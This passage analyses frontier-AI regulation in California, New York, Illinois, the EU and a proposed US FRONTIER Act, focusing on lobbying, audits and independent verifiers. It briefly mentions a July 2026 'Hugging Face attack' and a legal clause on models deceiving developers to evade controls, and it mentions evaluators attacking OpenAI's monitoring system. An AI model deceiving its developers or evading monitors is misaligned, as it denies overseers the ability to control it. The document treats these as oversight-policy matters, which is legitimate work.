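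Hochul proposed the weaker text herself, but who persuaded her is less clear. Gounardes accused technology companies and venture capitalists of "trying to literally write their own AI safety laws for us", and Bores said that some in the industry had presented SB 53 as the most a state should do. Both were describing opponents they had just fought, so their word alone doesn't prove that a company requested Hochul's rewrite. She may also have wanted New York's rules to match other states', or feared that a tougher law would drive investment out of the state.

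Leading developers' earlier work in California could still affect New York's law without their writing to Hochul. Industry pressure had helped to produce SB 53, and her staff could copy it nearly word for word. A company that wins an exception in the first state to legislate may get it in the second without asking again. Stricter clauses may spread the same way, because advocates in other states can copy them.

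### Illinois requires audits

In 2026, Illinois became the third state to enact a frontier AI law, SB 315. Like the California and New York laws, it relies on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). It also requires annual independent audits from 2028, two years before the audit clause deleted from California's bill would have taken effect.

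That weakens any claim that developers can keep compulsory audits out of every state law, but it doesn't establish that evaluators were responsible for including them. Accounting and consulting firms would also benefit from the work, and a legislator could have taken the idea from California's working group or its July draft. A developer might also have accepted audits because it was already paying for outside tests. Nobody can yet judge how strict the Illinois audits will be, because the first ones are more than a year away.

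### Requests and causes compared

The table lists the main changes in California and New York. It omits Illinois because there is too little public record of who asked for the state's audit clause to support a comparison.

| Provision | Early text | Later text | Who asked for the change | Evidence of the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State agency in SB 1047 | New Frontier Model Division | No division; some powers moved to an existing agency | Anthropic, and others in the industry | Strong: a letter beforehand, and the author credited Anthropic's concerns |
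| Audits in SB 53 | Every year from 2030 | None | Opponents of the bill | Fair: the committee cites opposition but names no one for this cut |
| Theft of model weights in SB 53 | Report any theft | Report only after death or injury | Opponents of the bill | Fair, for the same reason |
| Size of a catastrophe in SB 53 | More than 100 people killed or seriously injured | More than 50 | Bauer-Kahan questioned the higher number | Fair: she spoke before the change, but Wiener's office gave no specific reason |
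| Unsafe releases in the RAISE Act | Ban | Warning in the safety plan | Governor Hochul | Strong for Hochul, weak for any company |
| Incident deadline in the RAISE Act | 15 days in Hochul's proposal | 72 hours | Legislators | Strong: they negotiated it with her |

SB 1047 is the only clear case in which a particular frontier developer, Anthropic, asked for a change and the person responsible for the text said that its concerns had mattered. Even there, Anthropic may have succeeded because it was willing to offer support, rather than because it led in capabilities. Wiener faced a large industry campaign against his bill and needed a well-known company to say the rules were workable. A developer with less advanced models could also have said so, but its support would have been less useful if opponents had replied that the bill was aimed at other companies.

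### SB 53 in its first year

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. A month later Wiener said it was too early to judge the law, and by early December the state had still published little evidence for assessing it. The first annual summaries of safety incidents and whistleblower reports are not due before January 2027. The state's technology department must also report by then on whether to change the definition of a frontier developer.

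The Carnegie Endowment published a guide to the law in November, *Trust but Verify* (2026), written by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and eleven others. It calls SB 53 a critical first step and says that it inspired the laws in New York and Illinois. It also identifies several decisions that California still has to make:

- which companies the law should cover as AI develops
- how much detail a framework needs
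- how officials should sort urgent incident reports from minor ones.

Much still depends on how specific a developer's framework is. If it says only that the company "uses appropriate tests" for cyber risks, almost any test would comply. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that officials have no systematic way to check compliance and so depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The Carnegie report likewise calls for California to strengthen its evaluation system and make sure that the government hears enough about serious incidents.

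The Hugging Face attack in July 2026 exposed a possible gap in SB 53's incident reporting rules. The July 2025 draft covered a loss of control that damaged property, which might have included an attack like this. The final law covers a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, and no deaths or injuries were reported. A separate clause covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception occurs outside tests meant to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could dispute whether the attack met those conditions.

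The following month, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach another company's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. In 2025 OpenAI had told Newsom that companies following federal or international frameworks should count as complying with state law. Its new position came after an embarrassing accident, and it probably already had to adopt the measures it proposed. The measures would still bind competitors that had not had such an accident and address a danger that legislators had left out.

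People who later joined developers also helped to write the Carnegie guide. Cuéllar was an author, and Dean Ball, who has since moved to OpenAI, was a member of its advisory group. But another author, Conrad Stosz, works at Transluce, a nonprofit that studies and tests AI systems. Michael Chen has moved to the California emergency office that receives the incident reports. Evaluators thus seem to have been more visible in advising on the law's technical details than in negotiating its text.

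California has also started to reconsider the cuts of 2025. In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which regulate AI auditors but do not require developers to hire one, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. On 18 November he released recommendations that would go much further. Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the state would set baseline safety standards, require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and be able to order a dangerous model shut down in an emergency. The shutdown power would revive an idea from SB 1047, whose shutdown requirement critics had called technically infeasible, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

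The four outside experts named as advisers were Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. None worked for a frontier developer at the time, though Goldman had been an early product leader at Google. Their recommendations still need the legislature's approval, and developers will be able to ask for amendments again. In February, Wiener predicted that audits might return under California's next governor. He will be in Congress by then, so someone else will have to sponsor the bill.

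## Who wrote the European code of practice and technical standards

In California and New York, elected politicians controlled the text of the frontier AI laws, and companies and campaigners lobbied them to change it. The European Union (EU) asked thirteen outside experts to write its code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies could comment on the drafts and could refuse to sign the final code.

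The EU needed a code because its AI Act left out most of the detail. The act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, but it does not explain how to test whether a model can, for example, hack into a bank. The code describes one way to do this, though following it does not conclusively prove compliance. A company that does not sign the code must still obey the act and demonstrate compliance in some other way.

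### Thirteen drafters and a thousand participants

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, selected and appointed the drafters, according to the Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Five chairs and eight vice-chairs led four working groups, on transparency and copyright, the identification of systemic risks, technical safeguards, and company governance. In the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024), the thirteen described themselves as selected for their expertise, experience and independence, and for a balance of geography and gender.

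Nine of them wrote the chapter on safety and security. Its chairs were Matthias Samwald, a professor in Austria, Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Marietje Schaake, a technology policy fellow at Stanford. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, credits Samwald with good work on evaluations. It also says that one vice-chair, Nitarshan Rajkumar, co-founded the UK's AI Security Institute and that another, Alexander Zacherl, joined it very early. Some of the people who wrote Europe's rules on testing therefore had experience on the testing side.

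Nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part in the opening meeting on 30 September 2024. By the end, more than 1,400 participants had sent over 1,600 responses, according to a message to participants reproduced by CEPIC, an association of picture agencies. Participants included developers, smaller companies that build on developers' models, academics, campaigners and copyright holders.

Most participants had limited opportunities to speak. At the working group meetings, the chairs reported on their progress and selected participants made remarks, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *First Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*. Participants could also ask the chairs questions and answer the chairs' questions in online polls, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*. They could send written comments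 too, normally within two weeks.

Developers could do all of this and also met the chairs in separate workshops. The first took place before there was a draft.

| Draft | Working group meetings | Workshops for model providers | Written comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 14 November 2024 | Week of 18 November | 23 October, before the draft | Until 28 November |
| Second, 19 December 2024 | Week of 13 January | Week of 20 January | By survey |
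| Third, 11 March 2025 | Week of 17 March | Week of 24 March | Until 30 March |

The Commission had planned to publish the final text in May but published it on 10 July. It released no new draft after March, so for more than three months most participants could not see how the wording was changing. A company that knew what the chairs were considering during that time had an advantage over an evaluator that did not.

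### How the external evaluation clause changed

The first draft required companies to ensure "sufficient independent expert testing" of their most advanced models before release, for example by the AI Office and suitable third-party evaluators. It also required them, after release, to give outside researchers enough access to study the models and to promise not to retaliate against legitimate research. The draft did not define "sufficient", and the chairs asked participants when outside assessment might be "counterproductive or unnecessary". They also asked who would count as a suitable evaluator, given the "current immaturity of the industry".

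In the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chairs suggested that companies could test a model less deeply if they already knew how similar models behaved. Two models would count as similar if most AI safety researchers expected them to have very similar risks, and a company in doubt could ask the AI Office. The chairs also wanted companies to give outside evaluators "non-restrictive" access on request, along with time, computing power and help from engineers.

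The third draft strengthened the clause. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, welcomed changes since the second draft that made it harder for companies to excuse themselves from independent assessment. But it said the safeguards as a whole had become "considerably diluted" since the first draft, with fewer risks covered and weaker protection for whistleblowers.

The final text, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), requires a company to have both its own staff and qualified outside evaluators test a model. The company must give the outside evaluators what they need, which may include the model's chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. It must also give them enough time, and the chapter suggests at least 20 business days for most risks and methods. The company may not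 store or analyse the evaluators' test questions and results without their permission.

These terms are much better than evaluators often get. SecureBio, for example, had five days with GPT-6 Astra rather than 20. That does not prove OpenAI broke the code, because other evaluators may have had longer and the 20 days are an example rather than a fixed minimum. The clause also does not cover whether evaluators may publish their findings, one of the main issues in METR's agreements with developers.

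A company can skip external evaluation in two situations.

**The new model is about as safe as an older one.** The company must expect the new model to have no materially different way of causing harm, and the model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. The company must also know the older model thoroughly, so it will usually be one of its own. Suppose a developer releases a cheaper version of a model. The developer could probably skip the outside test if the new version broke into no more simulated banks than the old one, but would need an evaluator if it broke into twice as many.

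A company may proceed without a qualified evaluator if it cannot find one. It must start looking early, for example through a public call that stays open for 20 business days. If the search fails, it must take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The chapter does not specify how much extra caution this requires.

The exemption for similar models should rarely help a developer whose new model is clearly the most capable it has built, so the companies that advance fastest should qualify for it least often. The exemption for failed searches is easier to abuse. Evaluators count as qualified only if they have agreed to protect the confidential information they need to see. A developer could propose secrecy terms that no respectable evaluator would accept, then report that it had found nobody qualified. The AI Office could reject that excuse, but it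 would have to find out what terms the developer had offered.

### Who asked for the exemptions

The chairs themselves had raised the ideas behind both exemptions by the second draft. Companies could still have influenced them, because the chairs had held a workshop with developers before writing the first draft. But nobody has produced evidence like that for SB 1047, where the bill's author credited Anthropic's concerns.

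*Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, a position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, is better evidence of what some in the industry wanted from the clause. Its text, which names no author, objected that "non-restrictive" access went far beyond normal practice. It asked the chairs to recognise other kinds of outside scrutiny after release, such as bug bounties, in which a company pays people who report flaws. The table compares three of the paper's requests with the final chapter.

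| Request | Second draft | Final chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Remove quotas for engineers' time | For the highest risks, a possible target for hours spent drawing out a model's abilities, set at 75% of those spent on the largest non-safety project | No quota |
| End routine six-monthly reports on whether a company's framework is adequate and followed | Every six months, according to the position paper | An assessment at least every 12 months, or sooner if there are signs of trouble |
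| Accept alternatives to giving evaluators extensive access | Time, computing power and "non-restrictive" access on request | Outside tests with "adequate" access, time and computing power, unless an exemption applies |

The industry had more success with its first two requests than with its third. The chairs dropped the word "non-restrictive" but did not replace testing with bug bounties.

Even the requests that match the final text may not have caused the changes. A quota for engineers' hours rewards a company for spending time rather than for finding dangers, so an expert with no ties to industry might also have removed it. The first draft had also proposed an annual assessment, so the final text partly returned to the chairs' original idea.

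### The complaint about privileged access

On 30 April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, accused the Commission of letting large technology companies weaken the code. Drawing on interviews and lobbying papers, they concluded that the companies had "enjoyed structural advantages" (Euronews, 2025). CADE's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code* lists Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI among the companies they named.

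One of the lobbying papers came from Meta, which called the second draft "regulatory overreach", according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*. The European Writers' Council, which took part in the drafting, shared the campaigners' concerns about the procedure. *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, June 2025) similarly accused the Commission of giving a few leading American companies privileged access during the last stage.

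The Commission's timetable confirms that developers had more meetings with the chairs than other participants did. The Commission had already justified the workshops in March by calling developers the "main addressees" of the code, and said the AI Office was making the discussions transparent. Being the main addressees is a good reason to consult developers, since the chairs needed to know whether a proposed test would work on models that only the developers had seen. It is a weaker reason to exclude evaluators, who could have told the chairs when a developer was exaggerating the difficulty of a test.

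The two groups also raised concerns about conflicts of interest in the drafting. They said the Commission had not responded, and took the matter to the European Ombudswoman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025). When the code appeared in July, the safety chapter's chairs and vice-chairs published a statement, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, that did not address the complaint. They acknowledged "difficult trade-offs" and legal constraints but called the chapter the best framework of its kind in the world.

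The evidence that the extra meetings took place is stronger than the evidence that they weakened the code. The quotas disappeared and the range of risks narrowed, but the rule on outside evaluation became harder to avoid between the second and third drafts, while the developers' workshops were under way. Pressure also came from the US government as well as from companies, since the US Mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to oppose the code.

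Some lawmakers and industry groups criticised the third draft. Seven members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act protested that assessing some risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "suddenly entirely voluntary", according to Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Twelve digital industry associations still found the reporting duties too heavy, according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*. Criticism from both sides makes it unlikely that the industry had simply dictated the text, though it does not prove that the chairs found the right balance.

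### Who signed, and who interprets the code

By September 2026, 21 companies had signed the whole code, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show in other ways that it meets the act's rules on transparency and copyright. The chapter it signed contains the external evaluation clause, so outside testing was evidently not why xAI declined to sign the rest.

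Meta did not sign any part of the European code. A year later it signed the White House accord, which was much less specific about outside evaluation and had no copyright rules, so Meta's choices do not show which part of the code it found unacceptable.

The signatories have since gained a role in how officials apply the code. According to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance*, the AI Office chairs a Signatory Taskforce that helps apply the code consistently, and most signatories have joined. Membership is limited to companies that have signed, which excludes the evaluators and campaigners who commented on the drafts.

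Much of the code's effect depends on how it is interpreted, including how large a "minor" increase in a model's abilities can be and how hard a company must look for an evaluator before giving up. If the taskforce's members all favoured a lenient reading, the AI Office might hear no informed objection. The Office can still insist on a stricter reading, because it chairs the meetings and enforces the act. The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules against new models in August 2026 and will gain it for older models a year later.

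### What changed when experts held the pen

California's legislators deleted the audit requirement from SB 53 after companies opposed it, while the European chairs kept outside evaluation but added exemptions. One likely reason is that the chairs, unlike Senator Wiener, did not need a legislative majority or a governor's signature. A company that disliked a European clause had to persuade the experts that it was bad or get the Commission to pressure them.

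But the chairs needed companies to sign, because a code with no signatories would have achieved little. Developers could threaten to refuse together, which gave them leverage that no evaluator had. If all the leading developers had refused, the Commission could have written common rules itself, and the act's duties would still have applied to them. Refusing was therefore risky for companies too, which probably made the threat less effective than it would have been for a purely voluntary agreement.

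The chairs also did not control how many companies the safety chapter would cover. They wrote it assuming it would apply to only about 5 to 15. But the act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations carries systemic risk, and the chairs warned that hundreds of models could pass that threshold within a few years. Only the Commission could change how it applied the threshold, and the chairs asked it to do so. They also asked it to review the chapter regularly, for instance every two years, with input from independent experts.

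The published drafts make the European process easier to follow than the final negotiations over SB 53. The second draft briefly explained the chairs' reasons for its changes but did not identify who had asked for them, so an outsider cannot tell whether a clause changed because of an evaluator's evidence or a developer's objection.

The European case only weakly supports the claim that moving faster gives developers more influence. Developers got their extra workshops because the rules would bind them, and the rules also covered slower companies such as Mistral. If Nemitz and Oueslati are right about the final months, leading American companies then got more access than the rest. But the outside experts wrote a chapter with stricter testing terms than any US state had enacted by then, and they built it around the kind of safety framework that METR had helped design.

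### Standards committees and unpaid experts

The first draft described the code as a bridge until the EU adopted harmonised standards for general-purpose models. Such a standard would have different authors and would give companies more legal protection than the code, because it carries a presumption of compliance.

Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write most European technical standards and run a joint committee on AI called JTC 21. National standards bodies send experts to its working groups, which draft the standards. The national bodies then gather comments in their own countries and vote on each draft. If a standard passes, the Commission decides whether to cite it in the Official Journal.

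In this system, a developer's employee can help write a rule rather than just comment on it. The committee does not pay its experts, so their employers usually bear the cost. Suppose the work takes one person one day a week for two years. An evaluator with 30 staff would give up about 0.7 per cent of its working time, and the person it sent might be one of the few who could run its tests. For a company with 30,000 employees, the share would be a thousand times smaller. The company could also send several people to different working groups, and it might recover the cost if one favourable definition saved it from redesigning a product.

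Counting committee members by employer roughly shows who can afford to take part, but not who wrote a clause. A consultant may be working for a client who isn't listed, and five engineers from one company may spend a year on wording that nobody disputes. Experts also have to convince colleagues from other companies and countries, whose interests may differ from theirs.

JTC 21 has concentrated on standards for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that helps employers choose job applicants. The Commission originally wanted those standards by the end of April 2025, but the committee missed the deadline. The delay lets companies argue for postponing the legal duties on the grounds that they do not yet know how to comply.

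The Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* says standards for general-purpose models are expected in August 2027 or later. Until then, companies can rely on the code that the independent experts wrote. If a standard replaces the code, the committee that writes it will have to decide again whether developers must admit outside evaluators, and some committee members may work for the developers.

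## Licensing, choosing and paying independent verifiers

If a European committee decides that developers must admit outside evaluators, somebody still has to judge which evaluators are competent, choose one for each company and pay for the work. Several American proposals would assign the evaluations to independent verification organisations, private bodies that government licenses or recognises to check whether developers meet safety requirements. Most of the proposals let a developer choose and pay its own verifier, and critics object to this most.

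### Public goals and private checkers

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar who advised on California's November recommendations, calls her version "regulatory markets". Government would set the safety results it wants, license private regulators to pursue them, and hold those regulators accountable for the results. Developers would have to buy oversight from one of the licensed regulators. This summary comes from *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, a critical essay in AI Frontiers that was also published by the Institute for Law & AI, a research group.

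Dean Ball's version, in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, is voluntary. A developer could accept oversight from a private body that the government had authorised. In return, people harmed by a customer's misuse of its models could not sue the developer under tort law, the law on compensation for injuries. A developer could decline, but it could still face these lawsuits. Ball was a fellow at the nonprofit Fathom when he wrote the paper, and Fathom turned his idea into model legislation, a draft that lawmakers can adapt.

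Supporters of these schemes argue that legislators understand frontier models less well than developers do, and that a test written into a statute soon goes out of date. Private verifiers could update their methods faster. Ball wants several verifiers to compete on cost and technical standards, because nobody yet knows which approach works best. He also wants them to oversee whole companies rather than single models, because developers change their models almost weekly. A verifier could also pass safety information between rival developers, who might break antitrust law if they shared it directly.

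Officials who don't know enough to write a good hacking test may not know enough to recognise one in a verifier's application either, which weakens the argument from expertise. Judging a test is probably easier than inventing one, especially when rival applicants can point out each other's mistakes, but the officials still need some experts of their own.

### From licence to certificate

Suppose a state adopts Ball's idea and sets the goal that frontier models must not give criminals substantial help breaking into banks. A verifier applies for a licence by describing its hacking tests, the people who will run them and any ties they have to developers, and a state official approves the application.

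A hypothetical developer then compares the licensed verifiers. One charges $2 million and needs three weeks, while another charges $5 million, needs three months and wants a version of the model without safeguards. The developer hires one of them to test the model, read internal records and interview staff. The verifier finds that the developer rarely checks customers who ask for help with bank software. The developer improves its checks, the verifier tests them again, and the developer gets its certificate.

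A year later, a customer uses the model to steal from a bank. The bank sues the developer, arguing that a careful company would have blocked the requests. If the developer had a certificate, it could rely on its legal protection instead of having to defend its precautions in court, and the bank could sue only the thief, who may have no money.

That protection is the developer's main reason to volunteer, and it makes the verifier's standards especially important. The state gives up uncertain lawsuits after a disaster in exchange for better precautions beforehand, which depend on the verifier doing careful work. If the verifier is lenient, the public gets weak precautions and also loses the lawsuits that might have made the developer more careful.

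### California's law without the shield

SB 813, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, was initially similar to Ball's proposal. The March 2025 version would have had the Attorney General designate private organisations to certify AI models, and would have given developers civil immunity for harms caused by their certified models, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025).

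By June 2026 the bill was very different. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes a seven-member state commission that would have published a minimum standard and a more demanding "advanced" one. Two seats were for businesses that develop or deploy AI, and the other members were to include an academic, someone from civil society, a workers' representative and the Attorney General.

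The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), has neither the commission nor the immunity. Governor Newsom signed it on 9 September 2026. By January 2028, California's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for designating verification organisations and procedures for suspending them. Developers don't have to hire a verification organisation. If a company is sued over harm from its AI, an audit done to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A jury could therefore hear that the developer in the invented example had passed an audit and still order it to pay the bank.

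SB 813 became law without its proposed liability shield, although AI Frontiers describes it as a bill that failed. Connecticut had already created a pilot scheme in the spring, so it is doubtful that SB 813 is the first such AI safety law in the nation, as Sen. McNerney's office called it. AI Frontiers reports that Connecticut officials may approve up to five verification organisations, whose certificates will help companies in court without fully protecting them.

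SB 813 also leaves much of the detail to working groups, which must include engineers from competing AI companies and "AI safety experts". This guarantees the companies a part in setting the criteria for the people who will check them. The law reserves no place for evaluators, though one could qualify as a safety expert, and the agency may consult auditors separately.

### A register of auditors

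The companion law, AB 1405, covers anyone who audits the controls a company needs in order to comply with a California law on AI. From January 2029, nobody may sell or carry out such an audit without registering with the same agency. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives the text, which includes rules on independence:

- An auditor may not check its own work, or take a client when another interest or relationship would reasonably be expected to impair its independence.
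- It may not assign someone who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit as the client's employee during the previous 12 months.
- Nobody working on an audit may seek or accept a job with the client while it is going on.

An earlier version of the law would have barred auditors from working for the developer for 12 months after the audit. The final law lets an auditor join the developer days after finishing a favourable report. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's own independence rules instead.

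AB 1405 requires auditors to list any material gaps in the evidence or access they had, but it does not give them a right to access anything. Legislators cut a provision from SB 53 that would have made developers publish the limits they put on outside testers. AB 1405 restores only a little of that provision, because the auditor's report goes to the client and the bill does not require the client to publish it.

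Evaluators may have to register too. If a developer hired METR to check whether it follows the framework that SB 53 requires, METR's review would probably count as an audit of compliance with state law. A test of whether a model can hack into a bank might not count, since it measures the model rather than the company's controls.

### Who supported the California laws

Fathom sponsored SB 813, and several AI safety groups supported it. In June 2026, the philanthropic organisation Omidyar Network (2026) backed SB 813 and AB 1405 as a "thoughtful and durable framework". Technology trade associations opposed the June version of SB 813, and the Business Software Alliance (2025) had opposed an earlier version of AB 1405.

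Unlike the trade associations, the two leading developers supported the bills. Gizmodo's *Newsom Signs AI Industry-Approved AI Regulation Bills Into Law in California* reports that Anthropic endorsed them in August and that OpenAI announced its support only hours before Newsom signed them. Legislators finished the text of SB 813 on 30 August, so OpenAI's public support came too late to shape it, though the company may have spoken to them privately before then. Anthropic endorsed the bills earlier, but there is no public evidence of what wording, if any, it asked for.

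The developers gave up little by supporting these laws, because neither requires them to hire anyone. An agreed list of competent auditors could even save them trouble, for example when they have to choose an external auditor under the White House accord.

### The FRONTIER Act

The federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would require a developer to retain a licensed verifier if, over three years, it took in more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the verifiers. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill in July 2026, and it was in a House committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*.

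To get a licence, a verifier would submit a plan that sets out its tests, its staff's qualifications and how it will keep its methods current. The Under Secretary would have to find that the verifier is independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan is adequate. Expert panels could advise on the decision.

Once hired, the verifier would assess the developer at least every six months, including any models the company uses only internally. The developer would have to give the verifier timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems. The developer could impose security rules, but only ones narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, and the verifier would have to describe any serious limits in its report.

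The report would go to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same moment. METR's review of the Hugging Face incident, by contrast, went to OpenAI for comment before publication. Under the bill, a developer could still argue with a finding, but an official would already have read the original. Further deadlines would follow:

| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| 14 days after receiving the report | The developer tells the verifier how it will fix the problems |
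| 7 days after that | The verifier gives its opinion on whether the fixes are adequate |
| 30 days after receiving the report | The developer sends the Under Secretary its response and the verifier's opinion, and publishes a redacted copy of the report |

The Under Secretary could review redactions that looked too broad. If the verifier concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development or use.

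The bill creates reports rather than a certificate, and Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists no liability shield for developers. But developers would benefit because states could no longer impose new duties on them concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reports. The summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the target. The emergency power would also become the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophe. Developers that had complained of officials blocking releases without explaining why would get written reasons and a hearing.

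Verifying is harder than these procedures suggest, because the verifier has to judge whether a developer's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two honest experts could run the same hacking test and disagree completely about this, and much of the information about benefits would come from the developer. Developers would also not have to hire a verifier until a year after the Under Secretary had licensed one with room for a client, so they would never have to if no applicant was good enough.

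### The three texts compared

| Question | SB 813 | AB 1405 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Signed September 2026 | Signed September 2026 | In committee in September 2026 |
| Who approves verifiers? | California's Government Operations Agency | The same agency, through a register | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Must a developer hire one? | No | No | Yes, if it is very large |
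| Who selects? | The developer | The developer | The developer, from those with a licence |
| Who pays? | The developer may pay market rates, but not by result | The developer may pay reasonable compensation | Normally the developer; officials would write the rules on conflicts of interest |
| What access is owed? | None stated | None, but the auditor must report gaps | Timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems |
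| Public supporters | Fathom, Omidyar Network, Anthropic, OpenAI | Omidyar Network, Anthropic, OpenAI | Its sponsors from both parties, and Fathom |

The FRONTIER Act bans tying auditors' pay to the result of a separate annual audit, which checks whether large developers follow their own frameworks. The Act doesn't explicitly ban this for licensed verifiers, whose judgement matters more, but the Under Secretary could do so by regulation.

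A ban on payment by result solves only part of the problem. If a developer pays $5 million whatever the verifier finds, this year's fee gives the verifier no reason to be lenient, but the developer can still hire someone else next year. METR, which refuses payment from frontier developers, could do this work only if donors or a public fund paid for it.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment. Anthropic chose Accenture, which also promotes Anthropic's products. METR and Redwood staff spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's monitoring system, an arrangement that resembled embedding but ended with the project.

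An embedded evaluator can notice things that a visitor would miss, such as whether staff switch off a safeguard when a product is late. But it depends on a long contract with a single client, and its employees work every day beside the people they are supposed to criticise.

Whether Accenture counts as independent depends on the definition. In a June policy framework that the Assembly committee quotes, Anthropic proposed that an evaluator should have no financial interest in the developer and that individual reviewers should have no major conflicts. A firm that owns no shares in Anthropic but makes money from promoting its products might pass that test but fail the one in AB 1405, which covers business relationships likely to impair objectivity. It would also have trouble showing independence from the AI industry under the FRONTIER Act.

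Under Anthropic's other proposed terms, evaluators would see its unredacted risk report and most capable models, and would publish a review stating whether they disagreed with the company's main claims. They would have much more freedom to publish than METR had at OpenAI. They would have to keep trade secrets, but could otherwise generally publish what they liked, including complaints about how the company had treated them.

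AEF-1 sets a guideline of 20 business days for an evaluation, but neither California law gives a figure. "Timely" access under the FRONTIER Act would depend on what a developer or an official considered timely.

### Shopping for a lenient referee

AI Frontiers objects that developers would typically select and pay their own verifiers, which gives verifiers a financial reason to relax their standards. Competition between verifiers, which supporters value, could make this worse. If one verifier requires three months of testing and its rival requires three weeks, a developer in a hurry will prefer the rival, and the strict verifier may shorten its tests to stay in business.

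Fathom replies that the FRONTIER Act holds developers and verifiers to the same public standard and lets the government revoke a verifier's licence when its work "does not hold up in the field". Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, adds that licensing lets methods change as the technology changes. Ball's proposal also included safeguards against a race to the bottom.

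A simple model helps in judging these replies. Suppose a verifier has found that a developer's safeguards are inadequate. If it cared only about money, it would report this truthfully when

*p* × *L* > *B*

where *p* is the chance that a false report would be exposed, *L* is what the verifier would lose if that happened, and *B* is the future business it would lose by telling the truth.

The following figures are invented. The verifier expects to earn $10 million from the developer over several years. If the developer can choose its verifier, there is a 60 per cent chance that it will switch to another after a bad report, so an honest bad report costs the verifier $6 million on average. If the verifier writes a false report, there is a 10 per cent chance that it will be exposed and lose its licence and $30 million. If officials assign verifiers at random, the developer can't punish honesty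 by switching. The verifier might still hope for other work from the developer, valued at $0.5 million in the table.

| Arrangement | *p* | *L* | *p* × *L* | *B* | What pays better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer selects | 10% | $30 million | $3 million | $6 million | False report |
| Random assignment | 10% | $30 million | $3 million | $0.5 million | Truth |
| Developer selects, officials often re-check | 25% | $30 million | $7.5 million | $6 million | Truth |
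| Random assignment, officials hardly ever revoke licences | 10% | $4 million | $0.4 million | $0.5 million | False report |

Fathom's reply is about *L*, and the table shows that it could be right. If exposure is likely and expensive enough, a developer can safely choose its own verifier. The FRONTIER Act would require the Under Secretary to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had assessed turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier showed that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored. That exception would give verifiers a strong reason to put their warnings in writing.

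But officials can revoke a licence only if someone discovers the verifier's failure. A catastrophe would expose a false report, but by then revoking the licence would hardly matter. If no catastrophe occurred, the weak safeguards might never be discovered. Officials might also hesitate to revoke a licence if there were only a few verifiers and several developers depended on the one at fault.

The bill also reduces *L* by limiting lawsuits. Victims of a catastrophe could sue a licensed verifier only if it had caused death or serious injury by wilful misconduct, and they would need clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, a small nonprofit might refuse the work, since a single lawsuit could ruin it. However, the immunity also covers ordinary carelessness, so the threat of losing its licence would be almost the only incentive for a verifier to be careful.

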